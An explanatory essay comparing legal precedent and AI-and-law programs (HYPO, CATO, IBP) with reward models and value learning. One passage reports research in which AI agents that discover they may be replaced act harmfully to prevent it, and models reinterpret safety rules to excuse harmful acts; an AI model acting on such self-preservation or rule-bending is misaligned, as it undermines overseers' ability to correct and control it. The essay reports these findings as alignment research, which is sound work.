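# Lessons from legal case-based reasoning for learning values from examples

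## Learning from labelled examples and learning from decided cases

Legal case-based reasoning is the practice of settling a new dispute by comparing it with disputes that courts have already decided. Lawyers in England, the United States and other common-law countries, where judges' decisions form part of the law, learn it as a basic skill. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have written programs that imitate parts of it. Ethicists have a related method, casuistry, which compares hard moral cases with ones whose answers are clear and agreed.

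Developers of AI systems now rely on examples too. They want a system to act in ways that people approve of, but they cannot write down everything people approve of, so they collect human judgements and train the system to extend them to new cases. A system that infers how it should act from examples of human judgements, choices or corrections is called a value learner. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and their training data to precedent. However, a training example usually contains little more than a verdict, whereas a precedent comes with reasons, and lawyers have settled conventions for departing from it.

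### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The best-known way to train a value learner is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a separate reward model that scores new outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a large model, and it matters most for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define.

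The reward model r assigns each answer a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 points about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so it is largest when the model confidently prefers the wrong answer. The loss has no term for the reason behind a preference.

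A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies to users who have stated a false belief. In every pair, one reply corrects the mistake at length and the other briefly agrees with it, and the annotators always choose the long correction. Now take two reward models. The "correction model" gives a reply 2 points for correcting the mistake, regardless of length, while the "length model" gives a long reply 2 points, whether or not it corrects the mistake.

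| Comparison | Correction model: probability of preferring the correction | Length model: probability of preferring the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Long correction against short agreement (every training pair) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Short correction against long agreement (a new pair) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Both models fit the labels equally well but make opposite predictions about the new pair. A thousand more training pairs of the same kind would not help a developer choose between them. If the developer started with both weights at zero and trained in the ordinary way, the weights would increase equally, and the trained model would score the new pair at exactly 0.5.

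In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) divide the features of a response into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious features, which accompany it in the training data. Models rely on spurious features because of how the data is distributed, so collecting more data from the same distribution does not solve the problem. They propose adding ties, which are pairs of responses with the same core features and different spurious ones, in which each response wins half of the time. For the chatbot, a tie would pair a long correction with a short one. The correction model then has an average loss of 0.69 on the tie and the length model a loss of 1.13, so training begins to favour the correction model. However, whoever builds the ties has to know beforehand that length should not matter.

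Real reward models show the same looseness. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models trained on the same preferences but from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half of the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a wide spread in the scores of ten reward models with the same starting model and the same data, and rules out the harmless explanation that the scores differ only by a constant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that isolate superficial features such as length, and the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The pairs target known weaknesses, so the figure is not a general error rate, but it does suggest that the problem with the length model in the example also occurs in practice.

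### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers must follow or give reasons for not following. Most lawsuits don't produce one, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. When a court has to settle a point of law, its judgment has five parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue, and the result for the parties.

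The encyclopedia's main example concerns trust property, which a trustee manages for someone else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives such property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Three facts favour the beneficiary: (i) the recipient received trust property, (ii) the transfer was in breach of trust, and (iii) the recipient paid nothing. The recipient can point out that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property and that the recipient acted in good faith. The court orders the recipient to return the property, ruling that facts (i) to (iii) are enough to require this. That ruling is the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, which is the proposition of law for which the case is authority.

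Courts rarely state a ratio in fixed words, and it can be hard to identify. In one famous case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The result fits equally well with a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The chatbot example raises the same problem. However, lawyers have more information than the annotators' labels provide, because the judgment includes the court's reasoning, which tends to support one level of generality over the others.

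Under the doctrine of *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided"), a later court that hears a case with facts (i) to (iii) must follow the ruling even if it thinks the earlier court got the law wrong. Reward models are not bound by their training examples in this way. The Bradley–Terry model treats each preference as a noisy sign of an underlying strength, and a fitted model may contradict many individual comparisons as long as it does well on average.

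One way a court can avoid following a precedent is to distinguish it, by pointing to a relevant difference between it and the new case. Suppose the next recipient also paid nothing, but relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. The later court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift in this way keeps the property. The new ruling must retain the facts in the old ratio and add to them, and it must still support the result of the earlier case. The court therefore cannot use the recipient's good faith as the difference, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

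Overruling is more drastic, because the court declares the earlier decision wrong and removes its authority. Any court may distinguish a decision of the country's highest court, but lower courts cannot overrule it.

A recent American dispute contains all of these moves. In *Myers* (1926) the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss executive officers at will. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it distinguished *Myers*, reasoning that members of the Federal Trade Commission exercised no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect them from dismissal. President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that the appeals court that heard the government's request considered itself bound by precedent "controlling and directly on point".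 The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) then overruled *Humphrey's* by six votes to three. The majority considered the quality of the old reasoning, its consistency with other decisions, the workability of its rule and how far others had relied on it. It called *Humphrey's* "a result in search of a rationale", a phrase that could also describe a label given without reasons. On the same day the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of that body's distinct history, and the dissenters asked why this difference should count. The judges still disagreed, but having written reasons gave them a specific question to argue over, which was whether the commission's powers were executive.

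### Factors and dimensions

A program that compares cases needs their facts in a comparable form, and the two main forms in AI and law are factors and dimensions. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent in a case and always favours the same side. In a lawsuit over a stolen trade secret, a nondisclosure agreement signed by the defendant is a factor for the plaintiff, and the plaintiff's disclosure of the information during negotiations is a factor for the defendant. A dimension is a scale that runs from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. One dimension is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret. Zero is best for the plaintiff, and the defendant's position improves as the number rises.

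Dimensions go back to HYPO, a 1980s program, and factors developed out of them. Both add a direction to an ordinary list of features, so that a difference between cases can be seen to help one side or the other. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, contrasts them with standard case-based methods, which compute a numerical similarity between cases without representing whom a difference helps. A difference is useful for distinguishing a precedent only if it helps the side arguing against that precedent. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, imagine a plaintiff who took security measures but also told outsiders. The plaintiff cites *Bryce*, a 1982 case in which security measures were enough to show that secrecy had been maintained. The defendant replies that the plaintiff in *Bryce* told no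 outsiders. The reply works because disclosure weakens the plaintiff's position. An extra fact that strengthened that position would also be a difference between the cases, but it would not be a reason to depart from *Bryce*.

Legal experts supply these directions in advance. A reward model has to learn the sign and size of every weight from its labels and its earlier training.

### Three questions about generalizing from examples

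We can ask the same three questions about a court, a program and a reward model: how it determines which differences matter, what it does when examples conflict, and whether it can explain its generalizations.

A reward model's formula determines how it handles disagreement between annotators. If six annotators in ten prefer A to B, the best fit scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether the other four misread the question or hold different values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes pooled comparisons as a hidden rule for combining people's preferences, one that nobody has openly chosen. Written principles do not remove the problem. Anthropic researchers tested models on trade-offs between values and found that when a developer's specification of intended behaviour gives no guidance on a clash between two principles,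 the training signal becomes mixed and models resolve the clash in different ways.

A standard reward model outputs a single number, with no explanation. Language models can write a justification for almost any answer, but a fluent justification may have had no part in producing the answer. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) makes a related complaint that systems that predict the outcome of lawsuits directly from text often fail to provide usable justifications in terms of the appropriate legal concepts. Some recent results already count against the strong form of a broader claim, that systems trained on examples cannot tell relevant differences from irrelevant ones, cannot handle conflict except by averaging, and cannot account for their own generalizations. The broader claim still needs testing.

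Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for 26 trade-secret factors inside three open language models. They gave the models short stories, each written around one factor, and trained simple classifiers to detect that factor from the models' internal activations. The classifiers succeeded almost perfectly for all 26, but so did a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the stories. The experiment shows that the factors can be detected from the activations, but not whether the models have the legal concepts or just the vocabulary, or whether they would use either in reaching a decision.

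In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how giving a model reasons as well as examples affects what it learns. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the other's based them on American values. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the examples were consistent with both values, the reasons determined which value each copy learned.

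In a more realistic test, the researchers used the method on AI agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to excuse a harmful act, which looks much like distinguishing in bad faith. In one model, adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed subrules cut it only to 12%.

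OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. The researchers trained a model on a different set of documents, some meant to make it more aligned and others less aligned. The harmful effect of the second kind tended to disappear after reasoning training, and the choice of documents made no substantial difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. It is therefore uncertain how well reasons taught this way survive later training.

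## How HYPO argues both sides from cases placed on dimensions

Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and most later programs that reason from legal cases descend from it. A user describes a trade secret dispute, and the program's main output is a set of arguments that each side could make from past decisions, rather than a verdict. According to Ashley's *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), law has no right answers, only competing interpretations of cases and facts.

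American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The plaintiff must also show misappropriation, meaning that the defendant used information it knew to be confidential or obtained the information by dubious means such as bribery. Defendants usually reply that they could have found the information legitimately or that they developed it themselves. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* reports that the finished HYPO program had 33 cases and 13 dimensions for arguing about such claims.

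### Why similar facts are not enough

Courts' own comparisons show why counting the facts two cases share would be a bad way to compare them. In a famous line of decisions on dangerous products, judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because all five were dangerous without looking dangerous. In everyday terms, an urn has more in common with a teapot than with a car. The resemblance appears only when someone describes the objects in terms of the legal question, and for a question about import duty the same five objects might have nothing in common.

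HYPO therefore compares cases by their positions on dimensions. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, explain that each dimension has prerequisites, which determine whether it applies to a case, and a fact that sets the case's position on the scale. For the disclosure dimension, that fact is the number of outsiders the plaintiff told. If a case meets only some of the prerequisites, the program records the dimension as a near miss, because one more fact could make it apply.

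| What the dimension records | Values HYPO uses |
|---|---|
| Development time and money the defendant saved | Continuous |
| Number of outsiders the plaintiff told | Continuous |
| Security measures the plaintiff took | Eight steps, from minimal measures to nondisclosure agreements with employees |
| Share of disclosures made in confidence | 0% or 100% |
| Nondisclosure agreement with the defendant | Yes or no |
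| Whether that agreement was specific | Yes or no |
| Whether the plaintiff gave something in return for the defendant's agreement | Yes or no |
| Noncompetition agreement with former employees | Yes or no |
| Disclosure to the defendant in negotiations | Yes or no |
| "Vertical" rather than technical knowledge | Yes or no |
| Defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to change jobs | Yes or no |
| That employee brought product tools along | Yes or no |
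| That employee was the product's sole developer | Yes or no |

Only the first three are really scales. Some of the others can help just one side. For example, a bribe is a strong point for the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. So it was a small change for CATO, the program Ashley worked on next, to use only factors that are either present or absent.

### Searching a car without a warrant

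The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a warrant. Cars are an exception, because a car may be gone by the time a warrant arrives, although the police must still have probable cause. Bench-Capon uses this exception to show how dimensions interact, since it turns on just two of them. Urgency runs from an object that nobody can move to a car travelling on a highway. Privacy runs from something in plain view in a public place to an intimate body search. Dividing each dimension into three bands gives nine regions:

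| | Little urgency | Some urgency | Extreme urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little privacy** | The dimensions conflict | No warrant needed | No warrant needed |
| **Some privacy** | Warrant needed | Balance the two | No warrant needed |
| **Extreme privacy** | Warrant needed | Warrant needed | The dimensions conflict |

In six of the regions, one dimension is enough to decide a case. For example, the police need no warrant when there is some expectation of privacy and an immediate threat to the President's life. In the central region, a court has to decide how much urgency makes up for a given loss of privacy. A diagonal line through this region would represent an even trade-off, in which each extra unit of privacy requires one extra unit of urgency, and a curve would represent an uneven one.

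The two corners where the dimensions conflict are harder to decide. If urgency and privacy are both extreme, each would be decisive by itself, so the court has to say which value it puts first. Bench-Capon puts urgency first in the diagram but allows that a different preference would favor privacy. In the opposite corner, the object is in plain view and is not about to be moved. Bench-Capon describes this corner as falling on both sides, since the lack of urgency calls for a warrant and the lack of privacy makes one unnecessary.

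A single precedent settles far fewer cases than a line dividing lawful searches from unlawful ones would. Suppose a court allows a warrantless search that scores 4 for intrusion on privacy and 6 for urgency, on scales from 0 to 10. A new search with privacy 3 and urgency 7 is an a fortiori case for the police, because it is less intrusive and more urgent. At privacy 5 and urgency 7, both sides can argue from the precedent, because the new search is more intrusive but also more urgent. At privacy 5 and urgency 5, the precedent doesn't help the police. HYPO builds its arguments from these comparisons without drawing a dividing line. Later formal models used the same comparisons to set strict limits on what a court may decide.

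### Ranking precedents in a claims lattice

To choose which precedents to cite, HYPO arranges them in a claims lattice. The new case goes at the top, and below it comes every precedent that shares at least one dimension with it. Lawyers call a closely comparable precedent "on point", and HYPO gives the phrase an exact meaning. Write D(A) for the set of dimensions that precedent A shares with the new case. Then:

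A is more on point than B if and only if D(B) is a proper subset of D(A).

In other words, A must share everything B shares and at least one more dimension. Suppose the new case involves disclosures, security measures, a competitive advantage and a bribed employee. A precedent that shares the first three is more on point than one that shares only the first two. But the precedent that shares three is not more on point than one that shares only the bribed employee, so those two go on separate branches of the lattice. Ranking them by the number of shared dimensions would assume that every dimension matters equally, and Rissland and Ashley had no basis for assigning weights. The subset test needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unranked.

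Each side then looks for the most on-point precedent that its side won, provided the other side has nothing more on point. Each branch suggests a different way to argue the case.

### Three plies in *USM v. Marson*

One of HYPO's worked examples is a Massachusetts lawsuit over a machine that assembled blind rivets. USM Corporation developed the machine between 1954 and 1959. In 1961 the officers of companies that had distributed USM's rivets decided to make rivets themselves, but their own machines performed badly. They hired Frank Lahnston, a former junior engineer at USM, and supplied about 100 blueprints that had no title blocks but that Lahnston recognized as USM's. By 1964 Lahnston had built them a machine substantially the same as USM's.

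The main question was whether USM had done enough to keep its secret. USM had fenced and guarded the plant where it developed the machine, escorted visitors, and had its technical staff sign nondisclosure agreements. But guards did not generally inspect employees' briefcases, and nobody had stamped the machine's drawings "confidential".

HYPO sets out an argument in three turns, or plies, and in the first, one side cites a precedent. Three precedents sit directly below USM in the lattice. The plaintiff won only one of them, *Space Aero v. Darling*, so USM cites it. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with USM, and *Automated Systems*, which a defendant won, shares two. Neither is more on point, because at least one of the two dimensions *Automated Systems* shares with USM is not among the three that *Space Aero* shares.

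In the second ply, the defendants respond by looking for differences that help them. One difference in HYPO's description of the cases is that USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. The defendants can also compare positions on a shared dimension. For instance, if the defendant in *Space Aero* had gained a bigger competitive advantage, the plaintiff there had a stronger case than USM. The defendants then cite *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, both of which defendants won, as counterexamples.

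In the third ply, USM rebuts the response. It can distinguish the two counterexamples by the same methods, and it can emphasize any dimension on which it is stronger than a plaintiff who won. It can also argue that a weakness is not fatal by citing a plaintiff who was at least as weak on the same dimension and still won. HYPO's case base includes *Data General*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secret to 6,000 people and won. If plaintiffs have both won and lost after telling so many people, some other dimension must explain the different outcomes.

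The real court used several of these moves. A court-appointed fact-finder had demanded something like "eternal vigilance" from USM, and the trial judge dismissed its claim. In *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp*, Justice Abrams (1979) reversed the dismissal, holding that the law requires reasonable precautions, not heroic ones. The opinion places USM between two earlier plaintiffs: one that had only kept the general public out of its factory and lost, and one that had separated its manufacturing area, made employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and won. USM was much closer to the second.

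USM had also given plant tours to employees' families and to distributors, including some of the defendants. Abrams made the "not fatal" move by citing a decision in which tours by women's clubs and customers' representatives had not destroyed secrecy. The opinion contrasts that decision with one in which competitors had operated the secret machine and watched its process through a microscope.

Abrams quoted *Space Aero* too, but only for a remark about efforts at secrecy that had succeeded. So HYPO chose a precedent that the court found useful, though not the one it relied on most. The court also said that balancing the plaintiff's precautions against the defendants' conduct was appropriate. HYPO can show a reader both considerations, but it has no step for working out how much bad conduct makes up for how little security.

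Ashley assessed the program's arguments against the opinions in four lawsuits, including this one, and concluded that it compared favourably with judges and attorneys. The test was small, and Ashley was evaluating his own program.

### Hypothetical cases

HYPO is named after hypotheticals, the imaginary cases that lawyers use to test a position. The program generates them by changing the facts of the current case. Ashley and Rissland illustrate this with a new case based on *Crown Industries*, in which a maker of power packs for automatic doors had told a few outsiders about its design. The defendant cites *Midland-Ross*, where the plaintiff told 100 outsiders and lost. Crown replies that it told far fewer, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* told 6,000 and won. The defendant answers that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

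To show what Crown's case lacked, HYPO then suggests a hypothetical in which Crown's outsiders had made the same promise. *Data General* shares two dimensions with the hypothetical case, the number of disclosures and the restriction on them, while *Midland-Ross* shares only the number. This makes *Data General* the more on-point precedent and shifts the argument in Crown's favour.

*Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes five methods, including making a near-miss dimension apply, as in this example. The program can also make a case stronger or weaker along a dimension, push it to an extreme, switch to a related dimension, or move the case towards a decided one until they almost match. Rissland and Ashley drew on the questions that US Supreme Court justices put to attorneys. In a 1984 case about home video recorders, which Sony won, the attorney for the copyright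 owners argued that Sony was responsible if it knew that buyers would copy protected programmes. A justice asked what would follow if the owners of 10% of programmes allowed copying, and then 50%. The attorney replied that a single protected programme would be enough to make Sony responsible. The justice then asked about Xerox, which knows that some people use its machines to make illegal copies, and the attorney admitted that consistency required the same answer.

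Hypotheticals can also test where the line falls between two precedents. Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, uses examples from HYPO's eight-step security scale. Suppose controlling access to the premises is too little to count as adequate security, and marking the product confidential is enough. A new plaintiff restricted visitors' entry, which is between the two. The defendant might say that even restricting employees' entry, one step higher on the scale, would be inadequate. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that restricting visitors was inadequate, but the claim goes further beyond the precedent, so a court has more reason to reject it. A hypothetical lower on the scale than the new case is easier to accept, but it can only cast doubt on where the line falls.

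When a hypothetical exposes a problem with an attorney's proposed test, the attorney can keep the test and accept the result, narrow the test, or replace it with another. The holding in *California v. Carney*, a 1985 decision about searching a motor home without a warrant, contains the test that emerged from the hearing but not the argument that shaped it. The test covers vehicles that can be used on the highway and are found somewhere not regularly used as a residence.

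According to Bench-Capon, this partly explains why researchers dropped hypotheticals. They came to study how judges justify decisions in written opinions, which are produced after the probing is over. They also switched from dimensions to factors, and describing a case in factors means first settling the questions that hypotheticals were meant to raise. Bench-Capon found little or no work on the use of hypotheticals in legal argument after 2010, and even HYPO had used them less than its name suggests.

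Hypotheticals may be more useful to value learners than they were to law. Rissland and Ashley pointed out in 1986 that choosing which hypotheticals to pose overlaps with choosing which training examples to give a learning system, and that neither lawyers nor learning systems can wait for the right case to arrive. A legal hypothetical has only persuasive force because no court has decided it, but the developer of a value learner can show an invented case to annotators and have them judge it. For the chatbot that corrects false beliefs, one such case would pair a short correction with a long agreement, though HYPO's method would suggest it only if length were already a listed dimension.

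### Why not fit a boundary to the cases?

In the warrant example, a programmer could mark every precedent on the diagram and use a standard statistical method to find the line that best separates the two outcomes. Bench-Capon argues that this would not have suited HYPO, partly because the project aimed to model how lawyers reason, and people do not reason with cases in this way. The more important reason is that there were too few cases. Most of the 33 used no more than four or five of the dimensions, which gives roughly 165 readings at most, or an average of fewer than 13 per dimension. If the three true scales are divided into three bands each and the other ten dimensions into two, there are 27,648 possible combinations. Bench-Capon estimates that fitting a straight boundary would have taken hundreds or thousands of cases, though not one for every combination.

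A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons does not have this shortage, and researchers now tend to apply machine learning to legal cases too where large collections exist. But HYPO's cases show why a larger number may not be enough. The plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* told 100 outsiders and lost, while the plaintiff in *Data General* told 6,000 and won. A model fitted to these two results using only the number of disclosures would learn that telling more people helps the plaintiff, when it actually weakens the plaintiff's case. The plaintiff in *Data General* won because the people it told had promised confidentiality. If companies that tell thousands of people nearly always ask for such promises, a much larger collection would contain the same misleading pattern. As with the long corrections, the remedy is to add a different kind of case, here one with many disclosures and no promises.

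HYPO avoids the mistake because its builders fixed the direction of each dimension in advance. A developer can restrict a fitted model in the same way, by preventing extra disclosures from raising the plaintiff's score. That would keep some of the benefit of dimensions in a system with abundant examples, but only for features whose direction someone already knows.

The objection that lawyers do not reason by fitting curves does not depend on the number of cases. It matters when people need to challenge a decision, but not when the aim is only to predict what judges or annotators will decide, since any method that predicts well will do. The defendants in *USM* could read why the court treated plant tours as harmless and argue that their own visits were more like those of the competitors with the microscope. With a fitted boundary, they could have seen which side they were on and perhaps how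 far from it, but they would have had no comparison to dispute.

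## How CATO and Issue-Based Prediction tell which differences matter

HYPO lists the differences that help each side but does not represent the legal reasons why one difference is more serious than another. Ashley took up this problem after moving to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989. With a doctoral student, Vincent Aleven, he built CATO (Case Argument Tutorial), a program that teaches law students to distinguish precedents. *Teaching with Dialectic Arguments vs. Didactic Explanations* (Desai and Ashley, 2002) reports that students often notice that two cases differ but overlook which side the difference helps, and so make an argument that hurts their own client.

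CATO covers the same area of law as HYPO but has 148 cases instead of 33, and it describes them by 26 factors, 13 for each side, instead of by dimensions. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* shows that 14 of the factors correspond to points or ranges on HYPO's dimensions. The other 12 are new, and many concern fair and unfair ways of getting information, such as taking a product apart to see how it works or deceiving the plaintiff. A person reads each opinion and decides which factors apply, and the program then compares only the lists of factors, not the facts behind them.

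### Sorting the differences between two cases

One of CATO's teaching problems comes from an Alabama lawsuit decided in 1987. Tony Mason invented a cocktail named Lynchburg Lemonade, which made up about a third of the alcoholic drinks sold at his restaurant. He took some measures to protect the recipe but told part of it to a sales representative of the Jack Daniel's distillery, who understood that it was a "secret formula". The distillery then marketed the same kind of cocktail without paying Mason. No other establishment had copied the drink, though experts said it would be easy to copy.

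Mason's side cites *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a case that the plaintiff won. Comparing the two cases puts each of the 26 factors into one of seven groups:

| Group | Factors | Mason's position compared with Boeing's |
|---|---|---|
| For the plaintiff, in both cases | Security measures; defendant knew the information was confidential | Similar |
| For the defendant, in both cases | Disclosure in negotiations | Similar |
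| For the plaintiff, only in *Lemonade* | Unique product; identical products | Stronger |
| For the defendant, only in *Boeing* | Secrets disclosed to outsiders | Stronger |
| For the defendant, only in *Lemonade* | Information open to reverse engineering | Weaker |
| For the plaintiff, only in *Boeing* | Agreement not to disclose; restrictions on the outsiders; restricted materials used | Weaker |
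| In neither case | The other 16 | No effect |

The distillery can distinguish *Boeing* only with the factors in the two rows marked "weaker". A difference that makes Mason's position stronger gives the court more reason to follow *Boeing*. If all the differences were like that, *Lemonade* would be an a fortiori case and Mason should win. A plaintiff who wants to distinguish a precedent that a defendant won needs differences that make the plaintiff's position stronger.

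Desai and Ashley describe a student getting this wrong while playing the distillery's lawyer. The student picks reverse engineering, a proper distinction, but adds that Mason's drink was unique and that the distillery's version was identical. The program, arguing for Mason, answers that Boeing won without those two advantages, so a plaintiff who has them deserves to win even more. On a second attempt, the student picks the four factors in the "weaker" rows, and the program has no reply.

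One of those four doesn't really matter, though. The distillery can point out that Boeing had placed restrictions on the outsiders it told and Mason had not, but Mason's list of factors includes no disclosures to outsiders, so there was nobody to restrict. The restrictions helped Boeing only because they limited the damage from its own disclosures. The sorting still counts the restrictions as a distinction because that factor favors the plaintiff wherever it occurs.

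### How a related factor can fill the gap

Sorting the factors removes the useless differences but doesn't show how much the others matter. Past decisions can settle only a little of this, because CATO has 148 cases and there are more than 67 million ways to pair a combination of factors for the plaintiff with one for the defendant (thirteen factors on each side can form 8,192 combinations).

Aleven and Ashley therefore arranged the factors in a hierarchy, with the 26 factors at the bottom, more abstract ones above them, and legal issues at the top. The links stand for reasons, not categories. For example, an agreement not to disclose is a reason to conclude that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement, and a waiver of confidentiality is a reason to conclude that they did not.

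The hierarchy allows two arguments that HYPO could not make. Suppose the defendant in a precedent bribed an employee, while the defendant in the new case bribed no one but deceived the plaintiff. Bribery and deception are both reasons to conclude that a defendant used improper means, so the plaintiff can downplay the missing bribe by arguing that deception takes its place. If the new case contains no such substitute, the defendant can instead emphasize the difference by arguing that only the precedent involved improper means.

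*Arguing With Cases* (Bench-Capon, 1997) gives simplified procedures for downplaying and emphasizing a difference. To downplay one, the program climbs from the factor in question to the lowest abstract factor that something in the new case also supports. To emphasize one, it climbs for as long as nothing in the new case supports the next abstract factor up. CATO's own procedures are more selective because they also block an interpretation if other factors strongly contradict it, as Ashley and Aleven (1997) explain in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*.

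Both sides can use the hierarchy to argue about *Lemonade*. The following arguments use Bench-Capon's list of the issues to which each factor belongs. CATO would instead look for the closest shared reason below the level of the issues.

- **Agreement not to disclose.** The distillery emphasizes that Boeing had an express agreement and Mason had none. Mason climbs one level further and replies that both defendants were in a confidential relationship with the plaintiff, since the sales representative knew that the recipe was secret.
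- **Reverse engineering.** This counts against the value of Mason's information. The uniqueness of the drink bears on the same issue, so Mason replies that nobody had in fact copied it.
- **Restricted materials.** In *Boeing* these helped to show both that the defendant used the plaintiff's information and that it did so by improper means. Mason can fill the first gap with the identical products. Nothing in *Lemonade* fills the second, so the distillery can emphasize it.

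In the argument over the agreement, both sides accept the same facts but describe them at different levels of generality. The courts also had to choose a level of generality for the snail in the ginger beer. CATO's hierarchy supplies the possible levels but no way to choose between them. A shared reason low in the hierarchy makes a reply more persuasive than one near the top, so Mason's answer about the confidential relationship is weaker than one pointing to some other express promise.

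Some conflicts within the hierarchy have an obvious resolution, as when a waiver cancels an agreement. But Bench-Capon doubts there is a general answer to whether a defendant used questionable means if it deceived the plaintiff but also took the product apart. van Woerkom (2023) and co-authors have since extended a formal theory of precedent to hierarchies like CATO's, so that a decision about an intermediate reason can also guide later cases. They hope to use the theory to explain the decisions of AI systems.

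### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, tested CATO for three weeks in a legal writing course for first-year students at Pittsburgh's law school. Some students used the program, while a highly experienced instructor taught the others in small groups. The CATO students made a statistically significant improvement in basic argument skills, improving about as much as the instructor's students. But they were less prepared than the instructor's students to write a legal memo, which required those skills on a more complicated problem.

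A grader also marked CATO's own answers without knowing which they were. CATO was among the best in the class on the test of argument skills but below average on the memo. Its students had the same weakness, which suggests that comparing cases well is only part of a good legal analysis. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven attributes the students' result to teaching the skills one component at a time, and recommends including the complexity from the start.

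Desai and Ashley compared two ways of teaching the same material. The original CATO showed students a flawed argument and explained what was wrong with it. In a new version, CATO-Dial, students argued in a simulated courtroom against an opponent who took advantage of any mistakes. The 45 participants were undergraduates about to enter law school. They attended eight sessions in the summer of 2000, and the two groups used different versions only in the last two. On a final question about copyright, an area they had not studied with the program, the CATO-Dial group averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the other group averaged 2. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five questions.

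Only 22 students gave complete results, 15 from the CATO-Dial group and 7 from the other, so part of the gap may come from differences in which students finished. The graders did note that the CATO-Dial students more often avoided mistakes about which side a fact favoured, which fits the purpose of the exercise.

### Predicting who wins

CATO argues for either side and leaves the verdict open. Another of Ashley's students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, worked with him on a program that uses the same factors to predict verdicts, Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). It joins the five issues at the top of CATO's hierarchy in a logical model, which comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law:

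Plaintiff wins = trade secret AND misappropriation

Trade secret = information valuable AND secrecy maintained

Misappropriation = improper means OR (confidential relationship AND information used)

*Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) outlines how IBP reaches a prediction. IBP identifies the issues in the new case and hypothesizes which side should win each one. It then looks for past cases that went the other way and tries to explain them away. It combines its answers on the issues into an overall prediction and an explanation.

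IBP also treats some factors as stronger than others. A knock-out factor describes behaviour that trade-secret law clearly condemns or encourages, and the side it favours must win at least 80% more often than usual when it is present. A side that normally wins half of its cases would have to win at least 90%. A weak factor raises its side's chances by less than 20%, so the same side would win fewer than 60%. Weak factors can support other factors, but IBP does not treat an issue as raised if only weak factors bear on it. Experts decide which side each factor favours, and past cases help determine how strongly.

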